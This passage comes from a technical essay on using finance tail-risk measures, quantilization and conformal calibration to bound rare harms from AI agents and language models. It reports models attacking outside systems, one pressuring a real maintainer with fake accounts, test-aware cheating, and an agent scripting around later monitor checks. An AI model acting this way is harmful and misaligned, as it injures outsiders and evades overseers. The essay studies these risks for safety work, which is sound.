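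An agent with a limit on total loss also has a reason to take more risk after a good start than after a bad one. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, an investor with an expected-shortfall limit on final losses cuts risky holdings after bad results but keeps them after good ones, and may even increase them near the end. At every intermediate date reported, the investor's expected shortfall stayed below the final limit. But this check averages over all branches, so the agent with the live database would also have passed it.

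### Planning around future limits

If a monitor reapplies the limit after each step, an agent that plans ahead may benefit from avoiding the later checks. In the repair example, an agent that minimises expected shortfall from the start expects a later check to force it to restore the backup. It can avoid this by first writing a script that runs the quick repair automatically whenever damage occurs. The script lowers the agent's expected shortfall at the start from 70 to 65, and the later check may come too late to affect any decision. Ordinary optimisation would be enough to cause this behaviour. To prevent it, the monitor would have to check what a script could do in every branch before the agent starts it.

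The agent may also control how many allowances it receives. The conditional limit bounds total expected harm by the sum of the allowances, so an agent that divides the same work into ten times as many steps is allowed ten times as much expected harm. A ratio cap has the same weakness if the agent can decide where an episode ends. Ten linked episodes, each with a cap of 10, can reach a combined ratio of 10¹⁰, just like ten separately quantilized steps. Designers can avoid this by attaching the allowance to something the agent doesn't control, such as a customer or a calendar day, although an agent that works for months would then need a cap covering the whole period.

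## Which assumptions of the finance model fail for learned policies

Jiao and colleagues can calculate the nuclear operator's cheapest fund because their model assumes that the operator knows the probability of every state of the world and the size of the bill in each one, and can buy cover for any risk at a known price. The model also assumes that the operator can compare the fund with the bill on the day of payment, and that choosing a fund changes none of the risks. Real markets violate all of these assumptions to some extent, and finance has methods for dealing with several of the violations. A learned policy violates the assumptions in other ways, so only some of those methods still apply.

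### Knowing the probabilities

The one-date proof uses the real-world probabilities P to calculate both the expected loss, which has to stay within the tolerance, and the state price, which determines where the shortfall goes. The operator can infer the pricing probabilities from market prices but has to estimate P from history. Suppose the operator estimates the probability of the crisis in the earlier example at 0.1% when it is 0.5%. The fund that falls €50 million short in a crisis then has an average shortfall of €250,000, five times the tolerance, and the operator could not discover the mistake from prices alone.

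Unlike the operator, developers of a language model can compute the exact probability that the model assigns to any output. But they don't know how often each situation will come up in use or what each output will lead to. They have to estimate both from trials, and it takes a great many trials to measure rare harms.

Suppose a policy causes harm with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that n trials in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n harmless trials we can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. A bound of one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. If one of the n trials is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The agent that skips backups causes a harm of 40,000 when it destroys data, so it meets an expected-shortfall limit of 1 at a tail fraction of 5% only if it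 destroys data at most once in 800,000 jobs. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 2.4 million harmless jobs.

The calculation assumes that someone notices every harm. If reviewers catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth because it overlooked the set of transcripts containing it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a rate of harm, because the later search included training runs, logs and tests of many kinds, and probably only some of them could have led to such an incident.

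The trials must also resemble real use. If a model recognises tests, its test record is weaker evidence about its behaviour in use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the UK AI Security Institute's October report on an incident in its own testing, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders less often, but they could not confidently attribute the difference to better alignment rather than awareness of being tested.

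Two methods can reduce the number of trials needed. The first is to sample from a modified policy that causes harm more often, then correct for the change with the density ratio. If every harmful output is at least 1,000 times more probable under the modified policy, 3,000 harmless samples are enough for a bound of one in a million. But it is hard to know that the modification raises the probability of every harmful output, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The second method is to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, which could at best let 3,000 queries stand in for three million. Their forecasts apply to behaviours they chose in advance, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

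### Optimising on a small sample

An estimate becomes less reliable once an optimiser has used it to choose something. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate policies on 200 trials each, and each policy does something ruinous 1% of the time. About 134 will do nothing ruinous in their trials, and the developer will pick one of those. The 3/n bound applies to a policy chosen before the trials. If the developer picks from 1,000 candidates afterwards, the chance of a mistake adds up across the candidates, and the bound becomes ln(1,000/0.05)/n, or about 9.9/n.

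Portfolios have the same problem in a more extreme form. If one share happens to beat another on every day in the sample, an investor can, on paper, keep borrowing and selling the second to buy the first, and the measured expected shortfall falls without limit. Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008), in *The instability of downside risk measures*, report that for large portfolios and tail fractions below 10%, the optimisation fails with fewer than about two observations per asset.

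An accurate answer takes far more data than that. In *Contour map of estimation error for Expected Shortfall*, Kondor, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) calculate that at a tail fraction of 2.5%, which the Basel rules use, limiting the estimation error to about 10% requires 40 times as many observations as assets. For 100 assets, this is 4,000 days of returns, or about 16 years. The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed returns. In simulations with heavier tails, the point of breakdown hardly moved at practical tail fractions, though Kondor and colleagues expect the errors to be larger.

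Kondor and colleagues also doubt the usual remedies. Fitting a normal distribution to the returns reduces the requirement to about two observations per asset, but it assumes the shape of the tail, where real returns depart from the normal distribution and data are scarcest. Regularisation, which penalises extreme portfolios, also steadies the result, but they argue that a penalty strong enough to cure the instability would outweigh the data, and an investor might then do better to ask an expert. Later results are slightly more encouraging for one simple restriction, a ban on selling borrowed shares. *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an ℓ1 Constraint* (Papp, Kondor and Caccioli, 2021) finds that the ban lets the optimisation work with fewer observations per asset, partly by dropping volatile assets more often than steady ones.

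An AI policy has a similar restriction, because probabilities can't be negative. Its measured expected shortfall therefore can't fall below the lowest measured loss of any action. But an optimiser can still favour actions whose losses were low in the sample only by chance. The figure of 40 observations is for portfolios and gives no precise estimate for neural networks, which have far more adjustable parameters than their developers have examples of serious harm.

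### Planning for several models

Someone who is unsure of P can plan for a set of probability models. In *Cost-efficient payoffs under model ambiguity*, Bernard, Junike and colleagues (2024) look for the cheapest payoff that is acceptable under every model in the set. Suppose an investor wants €100 million in a year with a probability of at least 99%, in a Black–Scholes market where the share's expected excess return is between 0.2 and 0.4 times its volatility. If the investor trusts the higher figure, the cheapest plan costs €97.3 million, ignoring interest, and pays nothing in the share's worst 1% of outcomes. But this plan fails 1.7% of the time if the lower figure is correct. A plan based on the lower figure fails at most 1% of the time in either case and costs €98.3 million, so protection against this uncertainty costs €1 million.

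The lower figure gives what Bernard and colleagues call the *least favourable* model. Once the investor has found it, the problem is an ordinary one with a single model. Their solution requires that the set contain such a model and that the same events be possible in every model. For a learned policy, there may be no least favourable model. For example, if data loss is the most likely disaster in one model and a leak in another, neither model is the worst for every policy. Even if the same events are possible in every model, the solution can't account for a disaster that is missing from all of them.

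The dual form of expected shortfall already allows for some uncertainty of this kind. A limit of 1 at a tail fraction of 5% keeps the mean cost at or below 1 even if the assumed model understates the probability of every disaster by a factor of 20. The bound on a capped policy's tail also applies to errors in the model. If no outcome is more than R times as probable in reality as in the model, the true expected shortfall at β is at most the model's at β/R. A developer who thinks some situations could be ten times as common in use as in testing can limit expected shortfall at 0.5% in the tests to control it at 5% in use. However, no finite R covers a situation that has zero probability in the tests.

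Distributionally robust expected shortfall can go further, because it lets the outcomes themselves move. van Zyl (2025), in *Distributionally robust Expected Shortfall for convex payoffs*, takes the worst case over all distributions within a given transport distance of the assumed one. This is the Wasserstein distance in a different scale. Let d be the permitted root-mean-square error in the cost. The robust figure is then

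ES_β(c) + d/√β.

In the worst case, every cost in the tail rises by d/√β, where β is the tail fraction, and the others stay the same. The mean squared change is then β × d²/β = d², the maximum allowed. The increase is 10d at a tail fraction of 1% and 1,000d at one in a million, so an error in the model matters more when the tail fraction is smaller.

The set now allows costs that the assumed model treats as impossible, but only with small probability. The table applies the formula to the engineers in the coding example, whose expected shortfall at 10% is 109. The last column gives the highest probability that the set allows for the novel action, which has a cost of 100,000.

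| Permitted error d | Robust ES at 10% | Highest probability of the novel action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 141 | 1 in 98 million |
| 100 | 425 | 1 in 980,000 |
| 990 | 3,240 | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the reference is really a learned copy of the engineers that takes the novel action once in 10,000 tries. Its true expected shortfall at 10% is 209. With a permitted error of 10, the robust figure of 141 is too low because the copy lies outside the set. Raising the permitted error to 990 brings the copy into the set, but the robust figure is then about 15 times the true value. The designer would also have to choose 990 without knowing that the novel action exists.

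Van Zyl's theorem assumes that the loss changes gradually with the underlying quantity, as an option's payoff does with the share price. The loss from a computer command can change abruptly, because a command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a whole disk can differ by a single character. Measuring the distance between losses instead of between commands avoids the problem, but the designer then has to know the losses. Van Zyl calls robustness to all possible changes of distribution "in general an impossible goal". A robust limit can therefore cover harms that the original model leaves out, but only if they fall within the set of distributions around that model, and the designer has to choose the size of the set by guessing how wrong the model might be.

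### Knowing the harm

The operator's optimal fund is M = S + I(λZ), where S is the bill, so the operator has to know the bill in each state. The bill may depend on wages and interest rates in a complicated way, but the operator eventually learns it from the contractors' invoices. An AI developer may never learn how much harm an action caused.

If the measured cost is never more than e below the true cost, the true expected shortfall is at most e above the measured one. Tests usually give a classifier's average error rather than a guaranteed limit like this, and the average gives a much weaker bound. If the classifier understates cost by an average of u over the policy's actions, all of the error may be in the tail, and the true expected shortfall can be as much as u/β higher than the measured one, where β is the tail fraction. At a tail fraction of 1%, an average understatement of 0.5 could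 make the true expected shortfall 50 units higher than the measured one.

The same action can also be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the maintainer as simulated, but the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attack would have harmed nobody in a simulation, and a classifier that examined only the code could not have distinguished a simulated target from a real one.

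Finance's robust methods don't address this directly. The methods of van Zyl and of Bernard and colleagues vary the probabilities but keep the payoff in each state fixed. Using a ratio cap alongside the cost limit, as in the coding example, is a better fix.

### Risks without a market price

In a complete market, the operator can choose the fund's value in each state. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption leaves out unpredictable events, such as changes in regulation, because no one can hedge against them. When a risk can't be hedged, a payoff that depends on it can have a range of possible prices.

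For example, take the three states from earlier, with pricing probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, and suppose the operator owes €100 million only in a crisis. With a contract that pays only in the crisis, full cover costs €2 million. If the only contract on sale pays in both the downturn and the crisis, and costs 20 cents per euro of payout, full cover costs €20 million. *Cost-efficiency in Incomplete Markets* (Bernard and Sturm, 2026) defines the cost of a payoff as the highest price under any pricing probabilities that fit the market, which is €20 million here. This highest price is also the least money that guarantees the payoff. The paper proves that the main results about cheapest payoffs still hold in an adapted form.

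This kind of super-hedging is often too expensive, so *Convex Hedging in Incomplete Markets* (Rudloff, 2007) gives the investor a smaller budget and minimises the risk of the shortfall that remains. The risk measure can be any of a large class that includes expected shortfall. The solution again resembles a Neyman–Pearson test. In the example, an investor with €2 million could cover only a tenth of the bill.

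The equivalent of cover for an AI system is a safeguard such as a backup or a human review. Backups can restore deleted data, but no safeguard can recall a leaked file. A developer who insisted on full cover might give the agent read-only access, which would make it much less useful. Following Rudloff's approach, the developer could instead use a limited number of human reviews where they reduce tail risk most. But Rudloff's investor knows exactly how much is owed in each state, whereas the developer would have to rank actions by a classifier's harm scores and would miss any dangerous action scored as harmless.

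An operator can get a price quote for a safeguard, but a developer usually has to train or run the system with the safeguard in place to find out how much the safeguard reduces proxy reward.

### Comparing with a reference that did not act

The finance model assumes that both of the quantities being compared can be observed. A fund's operator can subtract the bill from the fund's value on the day of payment, but when an agent does a job, nobody sees what the engineer would have done on the same job. Testing the agent and the engineer in separate trials shows how each one's costs are distributed, but not how the two costs vary together from job to job, so it doesn't determine the distribution of the difference between them.

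The developer can calculate the worst case from separate trials. Because the expected shortfall of a sum is at most the sum of the expected shortfalls,

ES_β(policy's cost − reference's cost) ≤ ES_β(policy's cost) − (reference's mean cost in its best fraction β of cases).

For an agent that copies the engineers exactly, this gives the worst-case figure of 108 at β = 10%. The bound is safe, but it assigns a serious risk to a perfect copy. Comparing mean costs, or the two expected shortfalls at every tail fraction, avoids this problem but doesn't protect a customer who was safe with the engineer and is harmed by the agent.

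Software allows a better comparison because the developer can copy a project, give one copy to the agent and the other to an engineer, and compare the results. This works only if the consequences stay inside each copy. The comparison would also miss harms that appear late. For example, an attacker may not find a security hole until years after the job. Jiao and colleagues, by contrast, assume that each payment is known by its due date.

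### An optimiser that finds errors

A small investor's trades don't change the market. Buying protection against a crisis doesn't change how likely the crisis is, and the one-date proof relies on this when it moves shortfall between states while holding all probabilities and prices fixed. A large investor does move prices, but this usually makes each further purchase more expensive. A policy that exploits an error in its measured cost faces no similar deterrent, because the error works just as well each time until a developer corrects it.

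Selection alone can make a policy's cost look much lower than it is, even when the measurements are right on average. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a true cost of 20, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest measured cost will be about 13.5, so a policy that picks that action has a true cost about 6.5 higher than it appears. With a million actions, the gap is about 9.7. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over the actions, a ratio cap of 10 limits the average gap to about 3.5, the average of the worst 10% of errors, however many actions there are.

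A second measurement that the optimiser did not use would also reveal the problem, because its average for the chosen action is 20. But if the developer keeps retraining until a policy passes the second check, the optimiser is selecting for errors in both measurements. Any harm that neither measurement covers would also go undetected.

Errors may favour whatever lets the system finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They suspect this bias comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they describe their evidence as indirect. They also say that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged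 Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions. A measured cost based on a model's own reasoning could have the same flaw.

Mythos 5 gave better answers when asked directly. In simulated replays of the incident, the researchers took the summary it was working from and added evidence that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet it kept attacking in every observed run, even after 16 additions. A developer could use such answers to measure the cost being limited, but would need an outside control to enforce the limit.

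A policy may also behave differently when someone measures it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the environment measured agents' behaviour. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with flawed scoring. These results are tentative, but they suggest that a cost estimate based on obvious traps could be much too low.

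### The same assumptions under a ratio cap

Quantilization needs no cost model and no prices, but it still depends on information that a developer may not have.

| Assumption in finance | What a ratio cap needs instead |
|---|---|
| Known probabilities of outcomes | The reference's action probabilities, or samples of its actions |
| Known harm in each outcome | A reference whose average harm is small |
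| Cover for every risk at a known price | Nothing |
| A benchmark observed in the same state | A reference that is safe in the same situation |
| An environment that doesn't respond | A reference that the optimiser can't influence |

A sample can't show that the reference's average harm is small unless the size of a single harm is limited. A million trials have a 90% chance of missing an event with a probability of one in ten million, and that event could be harmful enough to account for most of the average. If no harm exceeds D, then n harmless trials show that the reference's average harm is at most about 3D/n and a q-quantilizer's is at most about 3D/(nq). With D = 100,000, a million trials and q = 10%, these bounds are 0.3 and 3. To show from the reference's record that a 10% quantilizer causes harm at most once in a million tries, a developer needs about 30 million harmless trials.

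Human behaviour has a much longer record than any test, but a developer can't draw thousands of samples from an engineer for every decision, and so would normally train a model to copy engineers. The usual training objective is the average logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to what people did, and rare mistakes barely change it. A copy that takes the novel action once in 10,000 tries scores only 0.0001 worse than an exact one. If that copy is the reference, the engineers' good record no longer supports the guarantee.

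One repair resembles planning for several probability models. The developer trains several copies, γ₁ to γₖ, and caps the policy against all of them at once:

π(a) ≤ (1/q) × (the lowest probability that any copy gives to a).

If even one copy has a small average harm, the policy's average harm is at most 1/q times that copy's, and the developer doesn't need to know which copy it is. The cap excludes any action to which at least one copy gives zero probability, so a mistake that only some of the copies make has no effect. But the cap doesn't remove a mistake that all the copies learned from the same data. The copies also have to agree enough for the cap to add up to at least 1 over all actions.

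A policy can't evade the cap by rewording an action. If every piece of text is at most ten times as probable as it is under the reference, so is every set of texts, including the set of all ways to write the same harmful command.

The cap protects less well in new situations, because it limits expected harm only to a multiple of what the reference would cause there. Suppose engineers end 20% of their jobs with a clean-up command that is harmless on the old system but causes a harm of 1,000 on a new one. The engineers would soon notice and stop, but a copy trained on their old records would keep using the command in 20% of jobs, causing an average harm of 200 per job. If the proxy rewards tidiness, a 10% quantilizer based on the copy would use the command every time, causing a harm of 1,000 per job.

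An earlier AI model with a clean record may be no safer as a reference. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A policy whose risk is capped relative to GPT-5.5's might therefore be much less safe in a setting without those obstacles.

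## Tail-risk limits tried on language models

Since 2025, several research groups have built limits of this kind, or similar ones, into the training or deployment of language models. In most of this work, a second model scores each answer for harm, and the limit applies to that score. The language models are small by current standards, with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. The harms are mostly single bad answers, such as toxic text, rather than the results of long tasks.

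### The limit on mean cost

In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a separate limit on harm. Raters compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model r and the second a cost model c. The developer then tries to

maximise E[r] − b × KL(π ‖ γ) subject to E[c] ≤ d,

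where b is the strength of the KL penalty and d is a fixed threshold. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the method turns the limit into a price: the policy trains on r − λ(c − d), and the training procedure keeps adjusting λ to balance reward against the limit.

A limit on the mean allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit d is −10, and a policy's answers have a cost of −12 in 99% of cases and 180 in the other 1%. The mean is −10.08, so the policy passes. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, simulates a similar problem with two hand-written policies in a world that has a 2% chance at each of 20 steps of turning permanently hostile. The aggressive policy earns more in normal conditions but loses an extra 10 when the world turns hostile. Over 200,000 runs, the two policies' mean utilities are nearly equal, at 8.75 and 8.87, but their expected shortfalls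 at 5% are 47.4 and 37.6. Almost all of the difference in shortfall comes from the extra loss of 10 that Duffey built into the aggressive policy. The simulation illustrates why a limit on the mean is not enough, but it involves no language model or learning.

It is also unclear what the cost in Safe RLHF measures. In a model trained on comparisons, the difference between two answers' costs is the logarithm of the odds that a rater finds the first more harmful. If 99 raters in 100 find the first more harmful, the difference is ln 99, or about 4.6, whether that answer is slightly ruder than the second or could get someone killed. Calculating expected shortfall requires the size of rare losses, and these comparisons contain little information about it.

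### First-order stochastic dominance

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on mean cost with a comparison between the whole cost distributions of the trained policy and a reference policy. Sort a policy's costs from lowest to highest and let Q_π(u) be the cost at rank u, so that only 1% of answers cost more than Q_π(0.99). The trained policy is better than the reference in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if

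Q_π(u) ≤ Q_γ(u) for every u.

Equivalently, the trained policy's cost is no more likely than the reference's to exceed any given threshold. Anyone who prefers less harm to more would then accept the trained policy's costs in place of the reference's, whatever their attitude to risk. Second-order dominance guarantees this only for risk-averse people.

First-order dominance is a strict standard. In the coding example, the engineers are careless or worse 10% of the time and ruinous 1% of the time, so the agent may not exceed either figure. Because harm raises the proxy reward, the agent does best by copying the engineers, which gives a mean proxy reward of 1.11. The policy that is careless 99.8% of the time passed the second-order test with a proxy reward of 2.00, but it fails the first-order test because its cost exceeds 1 every time.

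Many pairs of policies also can't be ranked this way, because each is cheaper at some ranks. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use two totals. Call them the saving and the excess:

saving = ∫₀¹ (Q_γ(u) − Q_π(u))⁺ du,

excess = ∫₀¹ (Q_π(u) − Q_γ(u))⁺ du.

The saving is the sum of the gaps at ranks where the trained policy has the lower cost, and the excess is the sum of the gaps at ranks where it has the higher cost. Dominance means the excess is zero, but the method requires only that the saving be at least some number κ.

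This condition is weaker than dominance, and weaker even than the limit it replaces. The saving minus the excess is the reduction in mean cost, so a policy that lowers the mean by κ must have a saving of at least κ. In the experiments, the reference's mean cost is about zero, κ is 10 and the Safe RLHF baseline has a threshold of −10 on mean cost. Every policy that meets the baseline's limit therefore meets the new one too, but the converse is false. Suppose the reference always costs 0, and take the policy that costs −12 in 99% of cases, but raise its cost in the other 1% from 180 to 2,000. Its mean cost is now about 8, so it fails the old limit, but its saving is still 11.88, so it passes the new one.

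Chittepu and colleagues also give each rank a weight. If the worst 10% of ranks have equal weight and the rest have none, the weighted saving minus the weighted excess is the reduction in expected shortfall at 10%. Increasing the weight gradually towards the worst ranks instead gives a *spectral risk measure*, a weighted average of costs in which worse outcomes count for at least as much as better ones. A large saving still guarantees a lower risk only if the excess is small. They prove the guarantee for an excess of zero and say that the excess typically approaches zero as training converges. Capping the excess directly would keep it small.

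### Making the comparison trainable

Training on the saving requires knowing how it changes when the policy changes slightly. Chittepu and colleagues sample answers from both policies, score them with the cost model and record the costs at a fixed list of ranks. They then treat the comparison as an optimal-transport problem, in which the two lists of costs are matched to give the lowest average penalty. The penalty for matching a trained-policy cost x with a reference cost y is (y − x)⁺. Pairing the lists rank by rank is one of the matchings that achieve the minimum, and its average penalty is the saving.

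The best matching can jump when a cost changes slightly, which makes it awkward to train on. A small bonus for spreading each cost over several partners smooths out the jumps. *Sinkhorn's algorithm* finds the smoothed matching by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of matches. Each answer's reward is then its usual reward minus the KL penalty, plus a credit for every listed rank whose cost is at least as high as the answer's. The credit is λ times the rate at which the saving would grow if the cost at that rank fell.

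This procedure has weaknesses in the tail. Without the smoothing, a slight improvement at a rank where the policy is already worse than the reference has no effect on the objective, because that rank's contribution to the saving stays at zero. The published formula also omits a factor that appears in the exact derivative of a quantile, one over the density of costs at that point, so it gives thin tails less weight than the exact gradient would. Finally, the sorted lists come from answers sampled during training, two per prompt, which will seldom include a very rare harm.

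### What the dominance experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers, and used the result as the reference model. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The baselines were the reference model and a Safe RLHF model trained with the same reward and cost models. The table gives averages over three training runs.

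| Policy | Safe answers, by the training cost model | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Value at risk at 10% | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Expected shortfall at 10% | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Linear weights | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Wang weights | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% |
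| Power weights | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

Five of the seven new policies gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, and two gave fewer, so the paper's statement that they "consistently" beat the baselines is too strong. The version weighted for expected shortfall shows the clearest effect, with a lower expected shortfall than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost. Both differences were several times the variation between runs. This suggests that training can improve the tail while worsening the average, at least on the cost model's own scale. By the training reward model's scores, this version was also somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the versions with equal, Wang, power and exponential weights were about as helpful.

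HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts for drawing out harmful answers, is a more independent test because neither its prompts nor the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, was used in training. The power and exponential versions won eight to ten percentage points more often than they lost. The expected-shortfall version was less than four points ahead, with standard deviations of seven or eight points between runs, so there is no clear difference. These comparisons also don't measure the tail, because the judge only decides which answer is less harmful. A policy could win most comparisons by being slightly more polite and still give extremely harmful answers in the rest.

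### Calibrating a deployed model against human ratings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Their method is *conformal*, meaning it uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. It needs an easily computed machine score for harm and a sample of human ratings, which it treats as correct. The limit on expected shortfall is a fixed number that doesn't depend on a reference policy.

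For each calibration prompt, the developer samples several answers and has people rate them all. For each cut-off on the machine score, the method records the worst human rating among the answers that pass. It averages the worst of these ratings across prompts to estimate expected shortfall, then adds 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. The developer starts with the strictest cut-off and relaxes it until this upper estimate reaches the limit. In use, the system samples answers until one passes, or declines to answer.

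Calibration protects against a poor machine score. If the score often misses answers that people find harmful, calibration against human ratings makes the cut-off stricter. The developer then has to sample more answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which are text openings that may lead a model to write something toxic. Meta's LLaMA 2 7B wrote 40 continuations of each. In place of human ratings, Chen and colleagues used scores from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on a skewed sample, and their rank correlation with the stand-in human ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. They set the cut-offs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. At tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%, expected shortfall stayed within limits from 0.15 to 0.35. The method also needed fewer samples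 per answer than two versions that were more cautious, and the number of samples fell as the machine scores improved.

The main guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the number of calibration prompts grows. For rare harms, a few thousand prompts may be too few. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to an answer with the maximum harm score of 1, every other answer scores 0, and the tail fraction is 0.01%. The true expected shortfall is then 1. But a calibration set of 6,000 prompts has a 55% chance of containing no harmful answer, in which case the estimate and its standard error are both 0. One of the more cautious versions avoids this error by assigning the maximum score to about the worst 1.8% of prompts, but it would then have to decline every request.

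The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, and only harms that raters can recognise.

### Training on the worst answers

Another group of methods maximises the average of the worst outcomes without setting a limit. In risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, the quantity for each answer is

G = r − b × log(π/γ),

which is the reward minus a penalty on the log density ratio. Training raises the average of G over the worst fraction β of answers to each prompt. An answer can fall in this tail because its reward is low or because the policy has made it much more probable than the reference did. The objective thus resembles an expected-shortfall limit on the log density ratio, except that a high reward can offset a high ratio.

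*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes the tail fraction β as an input, so the developer doesn't have to choose β before training. A hospital could then ask for more caution than a novelist. The method uses the threshold formula for expected shortfall, reversed because low rewards are the bad outcomes here. It trains the policy alongside a small network that predicts the best threshold for each prompt and β. A set of extra parameters, about 1% of the model, adjusts the policy to the chosen β.

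The main experiments use Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, continuing text without toxicity, and answering the harmful requests from the Safe RLHF work. The table shows results for the third task. The score is the negative of a published cost model's output, so higher is safer. Standard deviations over five runs are about 0.1 to 0.2.

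| Policy | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at β = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at β = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each β | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Single risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model nearly matches separate models, even though 20% and 80% were not among its training values. Training on the tail at all brings the larger gain. The policy trained on the worst 10% also did better over the worst 80% than the one trained on the worst 90%. An exact optimiser should show some trade-off, so part of the gain may come from easier training rather than caution. The film-review task shows the expected trade-off, but its results vary a lot between runs.

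These scores come from the same kind of reward or cost model that guided the training. Liu and colleagues also used Google's Gemma 4 31B to compare the safety of answers in pairs. It preferred the risk-conditioned model to the one without fine-tuning every time on the harmful requests, and slightly preferred the separate models to the risk-conditioned one. The gains thus also appear with a different scorer, although this check didn't average the worst answers. Liu and colleagues say that human evaluation is still needed and that there is no generally accepted way to choose β.

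The smallest tail fraction used in training was 10%. Smaller fractions need far more samples because a simple method learns only from answers in the tail, so at β = 0.1% it would discard 999 of every 1,000. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward answers more often, which gives the model more training on rare failures. This approach still depends on the reward model to detect failures.

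### Ratio caps on language models

No one seems to have published a test of a quantilizer on a language model, though one would be easy to miss because the name is so close to "quantization", a common way of compressing models. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest method, which limits how far an optimised policy can move from a safe one.

Let π be the optimised policy and γ the safe reference. For each action, the method takes the smaller of π(a) and k × γ(a), for some clip level k, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A low k gives a policy close to γ, and a high k gives one close to π. Rescaling raises every probability again, so the density ratio between the final policy and γ can exceed k. If the clipped probabilities add up to ψ, the ratio is guaranteed to be at most k/ψ. Suppose the coding agent's optimised policy almost always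 does something ruinous, which the engineers do 1% of the time. With k = 10, clipping reduces the ruinous action's probability to 10%, but the other actions have almost no probability, so ψ is about 0.1 and rescaling returns the ruinous action to nearly 100%. The density ratio is then close to 100.

Safety in this method therefore depends on how the developer chooses the clip level k. The developer reweights a record of the reference's actions and losses by the density ratio to estimate the mean loss at each level. The estimate allows for the next action being as bad as possible. Starting from the lowest level, the developer raises k until the estimate exceeds the chosen tolerance, then keeps the last level that passed. Prinster and colleagues prove that the mean loss then exceeds the tolerance by at most an amount that depends on how much k would change if one data point were replaced. Because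 this limit applies to the mean, it controls the tail only if the loss already measures rare harm.

A test of the method used Pythia-14M on an artificial task modelled on the design of biological molecules. The model writes sequences of 32 symbols, some of them infeasible, and tries to raise a score. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The limit kept that rate under control while the score still improved. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better scores than no limit at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The experiment shows that a developer can calibrate this kind of clipping for a language model and still improve its score. But the failure tested was common, harmless and perfectly detectable by a computer, whereas a ratio cap is most useful for rare harms that nobody can detect reliably. The paper's other test, on medical questions,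 filters claims instead of clipping the policy.

### Harms outside the measured cost

The four main methods differ in what they compare the policy with and in whether the evaluation could reveal a mistake in the measured cost.

| Method | Standard for the policy | Cost used in evaluation | Harm missed by the measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | A reference, plus a required saving | Training cost model, and a separate judge on HarmBench | Possible on HarmBench, but not reported separately |
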